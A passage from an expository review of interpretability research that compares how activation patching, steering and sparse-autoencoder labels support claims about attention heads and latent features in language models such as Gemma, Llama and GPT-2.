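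The synonym example also shows that an injected vector can override the instructions given to a real model. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found the same with a larger intervention in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token into prompts whose examples demonstrated a different task, and the model performed the injected task 77% to 95% of the time. The result doesn't show which head, if any, supplied the task.

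*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) comes closer to the arithmetic case. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", from which it learned to add one to every sum. Ablating six heads returned it to ordinary addition. They then added the heads' outputs to prompts like "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the next number up, another lowered the score of the number below, and a third raised the scores of all larger digits. Together with three weaker heads, they produced the complete "add one" operation. The operation transfers, but it would be misleading to say that each head carries it.

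A portable signal also needs later components that can use it. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied patterns in which the third word repeats either the first or the second. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector for repeating the first word to a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With nine later heads ablated, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. A transfer may therefore fail because of the later components rather than the head that supplied the signal.

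Transfer also doesn't require every kind of decodability. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models, applying each model's own final conversion to logits to its intermediate activations to look for the right answer. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, a function vector worked even though this method almost never found the answer. The evidence is limited because a vector can specify a task without containing the answer, and a more flexible classifier did find the answer in five of the ten cases. Still, the four tests can't be ranked so that passing one implies passing all those below it.

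### Do the causal heads encode the task?

With function vectors, the heads that make a model perform a task may not be the ones that represent the task in a general way.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. Earlier work had credited induction heads with in-context learning, partly because removing them lowered accuracy. But the heads that score highest as induction heads also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The drop in the earlier ablations probably came from removing heads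 that belonged to both groups, so it was wrongly attributed to induction.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the causal heads encode a concept in the same way when the format changes. They presented seven concepts, such as "antonym", as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They chose causal heads much as Todd and colleagues had, and also chose *invariant* heads, whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever the format. In all four models they tested, the top five causal heads and the top five invariant heads shared no heads, and the top twenty of each shared at most four.

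The two sets also steer differently. In one test, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". These were the largest increases in probability from adding an antonym vector:

| Format of the examples behind the vector | Causal heads | Invariant heads |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
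| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The causal heads seem to specify something like "give an antonym in this format". The invariant heads come closer to representing "antonym", but their vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples. Those vectors could strengthen a concept already in the prompt, but not start the task. So a claim that a head "represents antonyms" could mean that it encodes the concept or that it makes the model produce antonyms, and different heads would satisfy each meaning. Opiełka and colleagues don't know whether the invariant heads feed the causal ones or form a separate backup. They also selected for heads that encode all seven concepts at once, so they may have missed heads that encode only one.

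Even the set of heads identified as causal depends on the method used to choose them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* describes another way of choosing heads for function vectors. On one task, only two of the ten heads it selected matched those selected by the standard method, yet the resulting vectors worked about as well as the standard ones.

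### Which roles have to be portable?

Failed transfer counts against a role only if that role predicts successful transfer. Suppose that later layers compute

answer = F(x, s)

where x is the numbers in the prompt and s is a signal from the head that specifies the operation. Moving the head's activation should then produce F(x from the target, s from the source), which is the source's operation applied to the target's numbers. This prediction assumes that no other component supplies s, that later layers read s in the same form in both prompts, and that those layers are working normally in the target. A claim that a head alone tells later layers which operation to perform, in a code that stays the same across prompts, does entail portability. Quirke's results count against that claim for the heads he tested.

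*Performing* an operation is different. A head's rule is in its weights, while its activation holds the result of applying the rule to one prompt. If someone moved a name mover's activation to another sentence, we would expect it to bring "Mary" and not the ability to copy names. So each kind of role makes its own prediction:

| Claim about the head | Expected result of moving its activation |
|---|---|
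| It alone tells later layers which operation to perform | The source's operation, applied to the target's numbers |
| It performs the operation | The source's result |
| It moves numbers to where the model needs them | The source's numbers |
| It supplies something that every prompt in the family needs | No change |
| It specifies the operation jointly with other heads | Little change unless the other heads' activations move too |

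The third role has some independent support. *All for One* (2025) found that removing nearly 60 of the 64 heads in two middle layers of a Llama model did little harm to its arithmetic. Some of the important remaining heads attended to one of the numbers, apparently moving it to the last token.

A head might also have a role only in its usual context. On Cummins's account, a worker's function on one assembly line doesn't depend on whether the worker would be useful on another. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a possible case of this in the whole residual stream, rather than in a single head. Their models got better at two counting tasks as they saw more examples. But when Li and colleagues took the state of one token at one layer, just before the answer, and moved it into a prompt without examples, it recovered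 less than half of that accuracy. The models were clearly doing something to count, but that state didn't carry enough of it to work as well in the new prompt.

The roles of many heads may depend on context in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classifies heads using the task's own inputs, on the grounds that their roles depend on those inputs. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of 1,024 heads into operations, excluding attention that merely rests on an inactive token. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Copying such a head's whole activation could transfer several kinds of information at once, and the one of interest might be hard to distinguish from the others.

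But someone who says that L0H0 carries addition only in addition prompts has to explain what it does there, or the claim adds nothing to the ablation result. Researchers can test this directly because each term in the head's output depends on a single token. They could keep the attention weights fixed and replace only the term for "after" with the term for "before". If the model then subtracts the target's own numbers, L0H0 delivers the word that selects the operation. If nothing changes, the damage from ablating L0H0 must come from losing something else in its output.

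## What does steering show about how the model normally works?

Steering can show that adding a vector changes a model's behavior, but not that the model uses that vector when it runs normally. Similarly, turning the knob on the back of an alarm clock moves the hands, but the clock doesn't use the knob to keep time. In the function-vector experiments, adding a vector made a model produce antonyms, but a vector could have that effect without playing any part when the model produces antonyms on its own.

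Che and Li turned this distinction into measurements, separating four claims about a feature. *Association* means that the feature tracks a concept, and *control* means that editing it changes a behaviour. *Sufficiency* means that the feature's ordinary values are enough to reproduce the behaviour, and *use* means that the model's own computation depends on the feature. If a researcher finds a latent that responds to unfamiliar names and changes the model's answers by steering with it, they have evidence only for association and control.

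### Installation, removal and rescue

The method needs pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour. Let c0 be a question about something the model knows, such as a famous film, and let c1 be a matched question about something it doesn't know. The model declines to answer c1 more often. Let Z0 and Z1 be the feature's values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the rate of declining when the model runs on c with the feature set to z. The natural difference is

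Δ = Y(c1, Z1) − Y(c0, Z0)

*Installation* copies Z1 into the run on c0, and *removal* copies Z0 into the run on c1. Che and Li average the results over many pairs and express them as fractions of the natural difference:

installation = (Y(c0, Z1) − Y(c0, Z0)) / Δ

removal = (Y(c1, Z1) − Y(c1, Z0)) / Δ

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's value is enough to transfer the whole difference. A removal score of 1 means that the difference disappears without that value.

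*Downstream rescue* starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher keeps that edit in place, restores only the feature at a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

rescue = (Y with the feature restored − Y with the edit alone) / (Y with no edit − Y with the edit alone)

Removal and rescue both test whether the model uses a part. Che and Li take the larger of the two scores because either test can miss a part that is used. Removal can miss it when other parts carry the same information, as with max(a, b), and rescue can miss it when the behaviour needs several parts at once, as with min(a, b).

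All three tests keep the feature within its natural range, which steering need not do.

### The unknown-entity latent

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents by having Gemma 2 2B complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Then they looked for the latents that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity. Steering the chat version of the model with the unknown-entity latent made it decline nearly every question about unknown entities. Steering with a latent that responds to known entities made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

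Che and Li confirmed the basic findings. On new entities, the unknown-entity latent separated unknown from known with an AUC of 0.745, and the known-entity latent did so with an AUC of 0.874. Steering along a latent's direction also clearly controlled how often the model declined to answer. Of 400 questions about unknown entities, the model declined 33.0% normally and 79.0% under the published steering. The steered figure was 92.3% with the original scoring rule, which searches the answers for set phrases.

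The published method adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself, from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. At the entity's last token, this raises the latent to about 117.8, although its highest unedited value on a fresh set of 400 questions was 31.7. On that set, Che and Li changed the latent at the entity's last token only:

| Value of the latent | Questions declined | Change |
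|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% | – |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the 1.5-point change runs from −1.2 to 4.2, so a large effect within the natural range is unlikely. In the last row, the latent has the same value as under the published steering, but the effect is only about a quarter of the 46-point increase. The published steering also added the direction at later tokens, which presumably caused most of the rest.

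For the paired tests, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown entities with 148 about known ones. The model declined to answer the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Setting the unknown-entity latent to its matched value transferred 12% of that difference, and removing the latent eliminated 7%. For the known-entity latent, the corresponding figures were 5% and 20%.

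These are small effects measured on few questions. The 0.12 comes from 13 answers that turned into abstentions and 8 abstentions that turned into answers, a net change of five. All four intervals include zero, and the one for the 0.12 extends up to 0.34. This latent could therefore make a modest contribution, but it's unlikely to account for most of the difference. The sizes of the edits help explain the contrast with steering. On average, the latent was only 4.6 higher for the unknown entity in a pair, whereas the published steering raises it by about 113, roughly 25 times as much.

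A second experiment compared common and rare names for the same thing. The model answers more questions correctly about a game when it is called "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it is called "BFP4F", and common names also raise the known-entity latent's activation. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at one token and layer from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So the useful information passes through the residual stream at that token and layer, but the latent doesn't carry it.

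As a positive control, Che and Li set a refusal direction to a value within its natural range. This raised refusals by 29 points, so small edits can have large effects when a direction matters.

The steering result provides little evidence about why Gemma normally declines to answer. Whether the latent's label is accurate is a separate question about what the latent responds to, and none of this evidence settles it.

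### When a feature does carry the difference

Che and Li applied the same tests to a published set of 147 latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The latents are supposed to handle subject–verb agreement, so that the model prefers "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li also tested a *known–unknown direction* in Gemma and another in Llama 3.1 8B. Each direction is the difference between the model's average activations on known and unknown entities, so it doesn't depend on an SAE.

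| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement set, 147 latents | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

The agreement set carries nearly the whole difference between singular and plural subjects. The logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb averaged +4.10 for singular subjects and −3.21 for plural ones. Installing the singular values with plural subjects changed the average from −3.21 to +3.71, and removing them with singular subjects changed it from +4.10 to −2.85. Che and Li ran these tests on nouns that they hadn't used to put the set together. Random sets with as many latents and similar firing rates shifted the logits by at most 0.65, though the agreement set changed the residual stream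 only about twice as much as they did.

Holding a single latent to this standard would be unfair, because the agreement set has 147 members at six places in the network and handles a simple grammatical rule. The high scores are also for the whole set, so some members may account for most of the effect and others for none of it.

The two known–unknown directions are harder to interpret. Llama declined 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installing the direction raised the count for known entities to 280, closing 89% of the difference, but removing it lowered the count for unknown entities only to 287, closing 7%. In Gemma, removal had more effect than installation.

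Llama's scores look a lot like max(a, b), and Gemma's look a lot like min(a, b). If so, Llama may have other signals that an entity is unfamiliar, any one of which is enough, whereas Gemma may need this direction together with something else.

The Llama result has at least two other explanations, though. Later components may compensate for the removal, as they do in self-repair. Or Llama may normally decide whether to decline by a different route, even though the direction can trigger the same response. In that case, even an edit within the natural range would show only that the direction can control the response, not that the model normally uses it. The rescue score of 0.26 suggests that some of the effect does pass through the direction. Che and Li edited only the entity's last token, so removing the direction at several tokens and layers at once could help distinguish between these explanations.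 If the model then stopped declining, the original removal probably had a small effect because of redundancy.

### How the value gets written

There is more than one way to copy a latent's value, because an SAE reads a latent with one vector and writes it with a different one, the direction d. For the unknown-entity latent, adding 1 · d to the stream raises the SAE's reading by only about 0.28. To raise the reading by 10, Che and Li had to add about 35 · d. The stream can therefore contain an unusual amount of d even when the reading is an ordinary value, such as 15.

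With 147 latents there is a further complication, because adding one latent's direction can change the readings of the others. Che and Li compared two methods:

- The *decoder update* adds each latent's direction in proportion to the requested change, and accepts that the SAE's new readings will be slightly off.
- The *encoder-constrained update* searches for a change to the stream that makes the SAE read almost exactly the requested values.

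The more accurate readings reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.946 with the decoder update to 0.799 with the encoder-constrained one, and rescue fell from 0.877 to 0.560. Removal hardly changed (0.951 and 0.981). Both methods restored the preference for the right verb in about 99% of pairs, but the typical error in the size of that preference was 0.60 logits with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained one.

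This is because the later layers receive the residual stream, not the SAE's readings, and many different changes to the stream produce the same readings. So the scores in the table describe a feature together with a particular way of writing it into the stream.

### Dormant pathways

Keeping a feature within its natural range doesn't guarantee that the rest of the state is natural. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns a number x into three hidden values and combines them into an output:

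(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = h3 + 2 · h2

The output is always x and comes entirely from h3. h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call a value like h2 *dormant*.

Steering can control this network's output through h2, even though the network doesn't normally use h2. Adding α to h2 raises the output by 2α, but without steering, h2 is 0 on every input and contributes nothing. Checking h2's natural range would reveal this.

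Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) is more deceptive. Suppose a researcher copies the value along this direction from a run on x′ into a run on x. The two runs differ by x′ − x in h1 and don't differ in h2. But the direction gives h1 and h2 equal weight, so the patch adds half the difference to each:

(h1, h2, h3) = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = x + 2 · (x′ − x)/2 = x′

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 1 + 4 = 5. This is the same output that copying h3 would have given, even though neither h1 nor h2 drove the original output. The direction varies with the input because of h1 and affects the output because of h2.

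Che and Li's tests would not catch this. The copied value occurs on a real input, so it is within the natural range, and installation, removal and rescue would all score 1. But the combination of values never occurs naturally, since h2 is never 2 and h1 always equals h3. Che and Li acknowledge that natural values can combine into an unnatural state. They add that Makelov and colleagues' construction applies to activations inside MLP blocks, whereas Che and Li edit the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such cases.

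Makelov and colleagues went on to look for the effect in GPT-2 small. They took pairs of IOI sentences that differ only in which name comes first, and used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output. Here the effect was to make the model act as if the names were in the other order. They searched the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. These figures give the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, so anything above 100% reverses the preference on average:

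| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP block converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the block's output. Much of the learned direction lay in those dimensions. They supplied the difference between the sentences, as h1 does in the toy network, and the patch lost most of its effect when they were removed from the direction.

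The direction in the residual stream has better support. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it closely resembles the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These findings are independent evidence of which components write and read this signal, which the patching result could not provide.

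### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

They objected that the test would count h3 itself as an illusion, even though it is the one value that the network really uses. The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching h3 gives 5, but patching along only the part that affects the output gives 1.8.

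The 1.8 depends on leaving the readable part at its original length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion larger. Rescaling actually has the opposite effect. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h3 passes. But then (1, 1, 0) passes too, because its readable part points the same way. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6 and does better than h3. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block writes 768 numbers instead of one.

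Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that inputs make activations vary along many directions, and that there's no reason to expect later components to read all of them. They regard the effect as a fact about geometry, but would treat a convincing case in a real model as evidence of hidden causal structure.

They found the GPT-2 evidence unconvincing. Patching the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they took this as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the preferred name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure reports a reduction of about 50%, even though the model still prefers the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a job, so one that moves the preference halfway is important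 even if it can't reverse it alone. Both points seem right, because whether a component contributes to a preference is a different question from whether it can reverse that preference alone.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the geometric argument. Rotating the toy network's coordinates can give (1, 1, 0) the role of h3, so calling that direction illusory assumes that h1, h2 and h3 are the right parts. In GPT-2, they justify the assumption by noting that attention heads and MLP blocks tend to do different kinds of work. Their best evidence is probably another experiment, in which they replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect. Random weights contain no learned information about the order of names, so a successful patch doesn't show that the original weights contain any.

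By the end of the exchange, the two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reran the search and got nearly the same results: interventions changed about 70% of preferences in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They accepted the algebra and agreed that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups still disagreed about whether to call an effect illusory when the network can produce it but normally doesn't.

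Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proposed a way to measure this. They use the effect of copying the whole state at a given place as a reference point, since copying involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect. In the GPT-2 MLP block, patching the learned direction gave 46.7% and patching the whole state gave −8%, so the rest must have had an effect of roughly −55 points.

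But this comparison doesn't identify illusions. The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also exceeded the whole (140.7% and 123.6%). In the toy network, (1, 1, 0) exactly equals the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept this and leave the question of the label open.

Their results do give reason for caution about trained directions. The usual way of training DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find directions that have a larger effect than copying the whole state. At one word of a film review, copying the value along the learned direction moved a small model's verdict 8.5 times as far as copying the whole state there. When they trained the same method to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across many models and tasks. These experiments exchanged values between inputs, so the numbers don't apply to steering.

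### The case for steering

Steering can nevertheless reveal effects that ablation misses. If several latents share a function, ablating one may change nothing, while steering any one of them may produce the behaviour. Ablation also can't test a latent that is inactive on a given prompt, because its value is already zero.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used steering to sort hundreds of latents in Gemma 3 4B. They wanted to know how the model represents its default assistant character, the personas users assign to it, and the characters in stories it writes. They added or subtracted twice each latent's peak activation at every token and had another model describe what changed in the output. Steering with some latents made the model abandon an assigned persona and comment on how it would play the part. This effect would have been hard to predict from the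 texts on which the latents were active.

Pushes of this size can change a model's output whatever their direction, so Danilov and colleagues ran the same procedure on 50 random directions per layer. Depending on the layer, 40% to 72% of these also had an effect consistent enough to pass the filter. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent means anything. The kind of effect was more informative, because 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect that held across different types of prompt, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected latents.

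None of the random directions brought out the assistant character, while 15 of the 529 selected latents did. This difference is suggestive but not large. If random directions brought out the character at the same rates as the latents in each layer, we would expect only three or four cases among the 86 that passed, with roughly a 3% chance of seeing none. Latents drawn at random from the SAE would be a fairer comparison, since they are more likely than arbitrary directions to match patterns in the model's activations.

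Subtracting a direction also differs from ablation. Ablation sets these latents to zero, the lowest value they can take, whereas subtracting twice the peak activation pushes them far below zero.

A more general objection is that steering puts the model into states that it would never reach otherwise. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a strict version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They show that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so they reach only isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting one of those points by a steering vector almost never lands on another. Even if someone chooses the vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the two runs differ at the next.

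However, an exact match is a very demanding standard. Even a shift of one billionth would usually fail it, though it would make no practical difference. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt comes close to a match. The same reasoning seems to apply to most ablations and installations, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer them to steering.

In experiments on three small models, they used a procedure that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the closest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model gave its normal, unsteered response to it. A steered state thus seems to be the original prompt's state plus a displacement, rather than a state that another prompt of the same length would produce.

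Much of steering's advantage doesn't depend on extreme values. Installation, like steering, adds something to a run, so it can also detect a latent that duplicates what others do. Installing the unknown-entity latent transferred 0.12 of the difference. Strong steering is still useful for finding candidates, which researchers can then test with smaller pushes. Danilov and colleagues tested some of their latents this way, at a quarter and a half of the average peak activation. Several still moved the model's internal state towards or away from the personas more than comparable random latents did.

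Installing one latent at a time may not distinguish a latent that is one of several contributors from one that has no role. If eight latents contributed equally and their effects added up, each would score about 0.12, which is what the unknown-entity latent scored. To tell which case applies, researchers could install the matched values of related latents in larger and larger groups, and compare the scores with those of random groups of the same size.

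## How can we tell which concept a feature stands for?

A label such as "unknown entity" describes what makes a latent activate. It also suggests what the latent does to the rest of the model, and implies that the latent is a single thing that another researcher could find again. The description can be right even if the other two claims are wrong. A latent could activate on unfamiliar names but make the model write about something else, and a second SAE trained on the same model might not contain it.

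### Labelling from examples, then steering

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description. Researchers score the description by having a model use it to predict how active the latent will be on other texts, then comparing the predictions with the real values. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such a label depends only on when the latent is active. Researchers therefore rely on steering to check whether the label also describes what the latent does.

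This combination became well known in 2024, when Anthropic applied SAEs with up to about 34 million latents to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The most famous result was a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic amplified to create "Golden Gate Claude". Ronge and colleagues describe another example from the same study. Anthropic set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest activation and asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

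The label fits this answer, but so would "bridges" or "crossing water". From a single steered answer, we can rule out labels unrelated to bridges, but we can't tell which of the related ones is right. When Ronge and colleagues tried the same methods on Llama 3.1, they reproduced the basic labelling and steering. But the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

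### What makes a latent activate?

The texts that most strongly activate a latent usually have several things in common, and a label names one of them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for latents that earlier methods would have labelled "reasoning". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared worked solutions with ordinary web text and took the 100 latents whose activations differed most. Worked solutions contain reasoning, but also many words like "wait" and "let's".

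Ma and colleagues therefore inserted a few of the words that activate each latent most strongly into the web text. This raised the activation of 45 to 90 of the 100 latents, depending on the combination. Those totals include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and count the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. The effect was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23 to 66 latents.

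For 248 of the latents that inserted words did not activate, the researchers asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Every latent failed this test of whether it detects reasoning, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

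This is good evidence against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but the test is hard to pass. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly might also have failed. Running the same search on latents with uncontroversial labels would show how many of them pass. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning may be spread over many latents, none of which tracks it alone.

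They offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation contains a verbal cue with strength 1 along one direction, and a reasoning component spread at random over 100 other directions. If the component's total length is also about 1, each of its 100 strengths is typically about 0.1. Now give the SAE exactly the right directions and let it minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths. The solution moves every strength towards zero by λ/2:

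z_i = sign(h_i) · max(|h_i| − λ/2, 0)

With λ = 0.6, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while nearly all the others become zero. Ma and colleagues' bound implies that less than 0.3% of the reasoning component's squared length remains. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the few largest activations. The model is simplified, but it shows how an SAE could discard most of the reasoning and keep the word "wait", even though the two are equally prominent in the activation.

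Steering would not have exposed the mistake. Turning up a latent that detects "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, which might change how it solves the rest of the problem. Ma and colleagues steered with three latents, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the first two are large drops. Since they added twice each latent's highest activation, the drops may reflect general damage to the model and are weak evidence about reasoning either way.

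### What a latent detects and what it promotes

A correct description of the text that activates a feature can still miss how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and financial competition. Those texts alone would suggest the label "competition", but turning up the feature makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

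Researchers compared labels based on the texts that activate a feature with two kinds of label based on its outputs. One kind uses the tokens whose logits rise when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's output matrix, and the other uses the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is turned up. To test a label against the outputs, the researchers generated texts by steering with the feature and with two random features, then asked a language model which of the three sets fitted the label. To test it against the inputs, they had a model write sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature if the label was right.

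Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test. Combining them usually did best on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE latents:

| Relation between the labels | Latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41 |
| Different aspects that make sense together, as with "war" | 23 |
| Output label more general | 23 |
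| No clear relation | 13 |

They made this comparison with labels that had passed both tests, so the disagreements can't all come from badly written labels.

Output labels can also help when there are no activating texts to read. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output labels to write prompts for latents that seemed never to activate, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% in MLP layers.

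Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the distinction in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They project each latent's direction onto the vocabulary and take the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The *input score* is the share of the latent's activating tokens that appear in this list. The *output score* measures how much turning the latent up promotes tokens in the list. High input scores occurred mainly in early layers of Gemma 2 and high output scores in late ones, and few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as successful.

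Arad and colleagues found that latents seldom detect and promote the same words. These scores don't establish that late latents lack a clear trigger. The "war" feature, for example, would have a low input score because it activates on words about business and promotes a different word.

In one of Arad and colleagues' failed steering attempts, they used a latent in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" and whose direction also projects onto "primary". Turning it up strongly made the model write "school school school". Apparently, later layers responded as if the current word were "primary" and predicted what usually follows it. Arad and colleagues consider this latent a poor choice for steering, but the result suggests that its role is to signal to later layers which word the model has just read.

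A latent's activations can also mislead us about how much it affects the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examines fifteen latents, from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, that respond selectively to particular names in the IOI task. Ablating one reduced the model's preference for its name by about 0.7 logits, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with all fifteen ablated. The more selective latents tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the effects weakened considerably, even where the latents still activated as before.

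### Concepts and operations

Giving a latent an output label assumes that it has roughly the same effect wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded the change in all the logits each time, and scaled each change to length one. The average cosine similarity between pairs of changes measures how consistent the effect is, and it equals 1 if every removal changes the logits in the same direction.

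They compared concept-like latents, which they found through facts such as which country a city is in, with function-like latents, which they found through operations such as copying a word from the prompt. These are the totals for three SAEs:

| | Concept-like | Function-like |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with enough data | 10,632 | 239 |
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Some low-dimensional pattern | 2,032 | 3 |

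The function-like result makes sense because a latent that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effect on the logits changes even though it performs the same operation. Its label would have to be a rule, like the rule for a name mover, because no list of promoted words could describe it.

The result for concept-like latents is more surprising, because only about 0.2% of them had one consistent direction. Removing a "France" latent might make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in the next. About a fifth of the concept-like latents had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, so they are more orderly than the function-like ones. But for most latents in both groups, the method found no simple pattern.

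The experiment by Hoang and colleagues doesn't provide enough support for calling these latents "function-like". They chose the latents for being active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Removing nine of them together lowered accuracy on one lookup task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the set matters for the task, but it doesn't show that any one of the nine performs a lookup. They also studied only one layer of one model.

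### The steering grid

A steering test usually tries one latent at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) treat this as one cell of a grid. Each row is something to steer with (the latent alone, several latents together, or a random direction), and each column is a strength, which can be negative.

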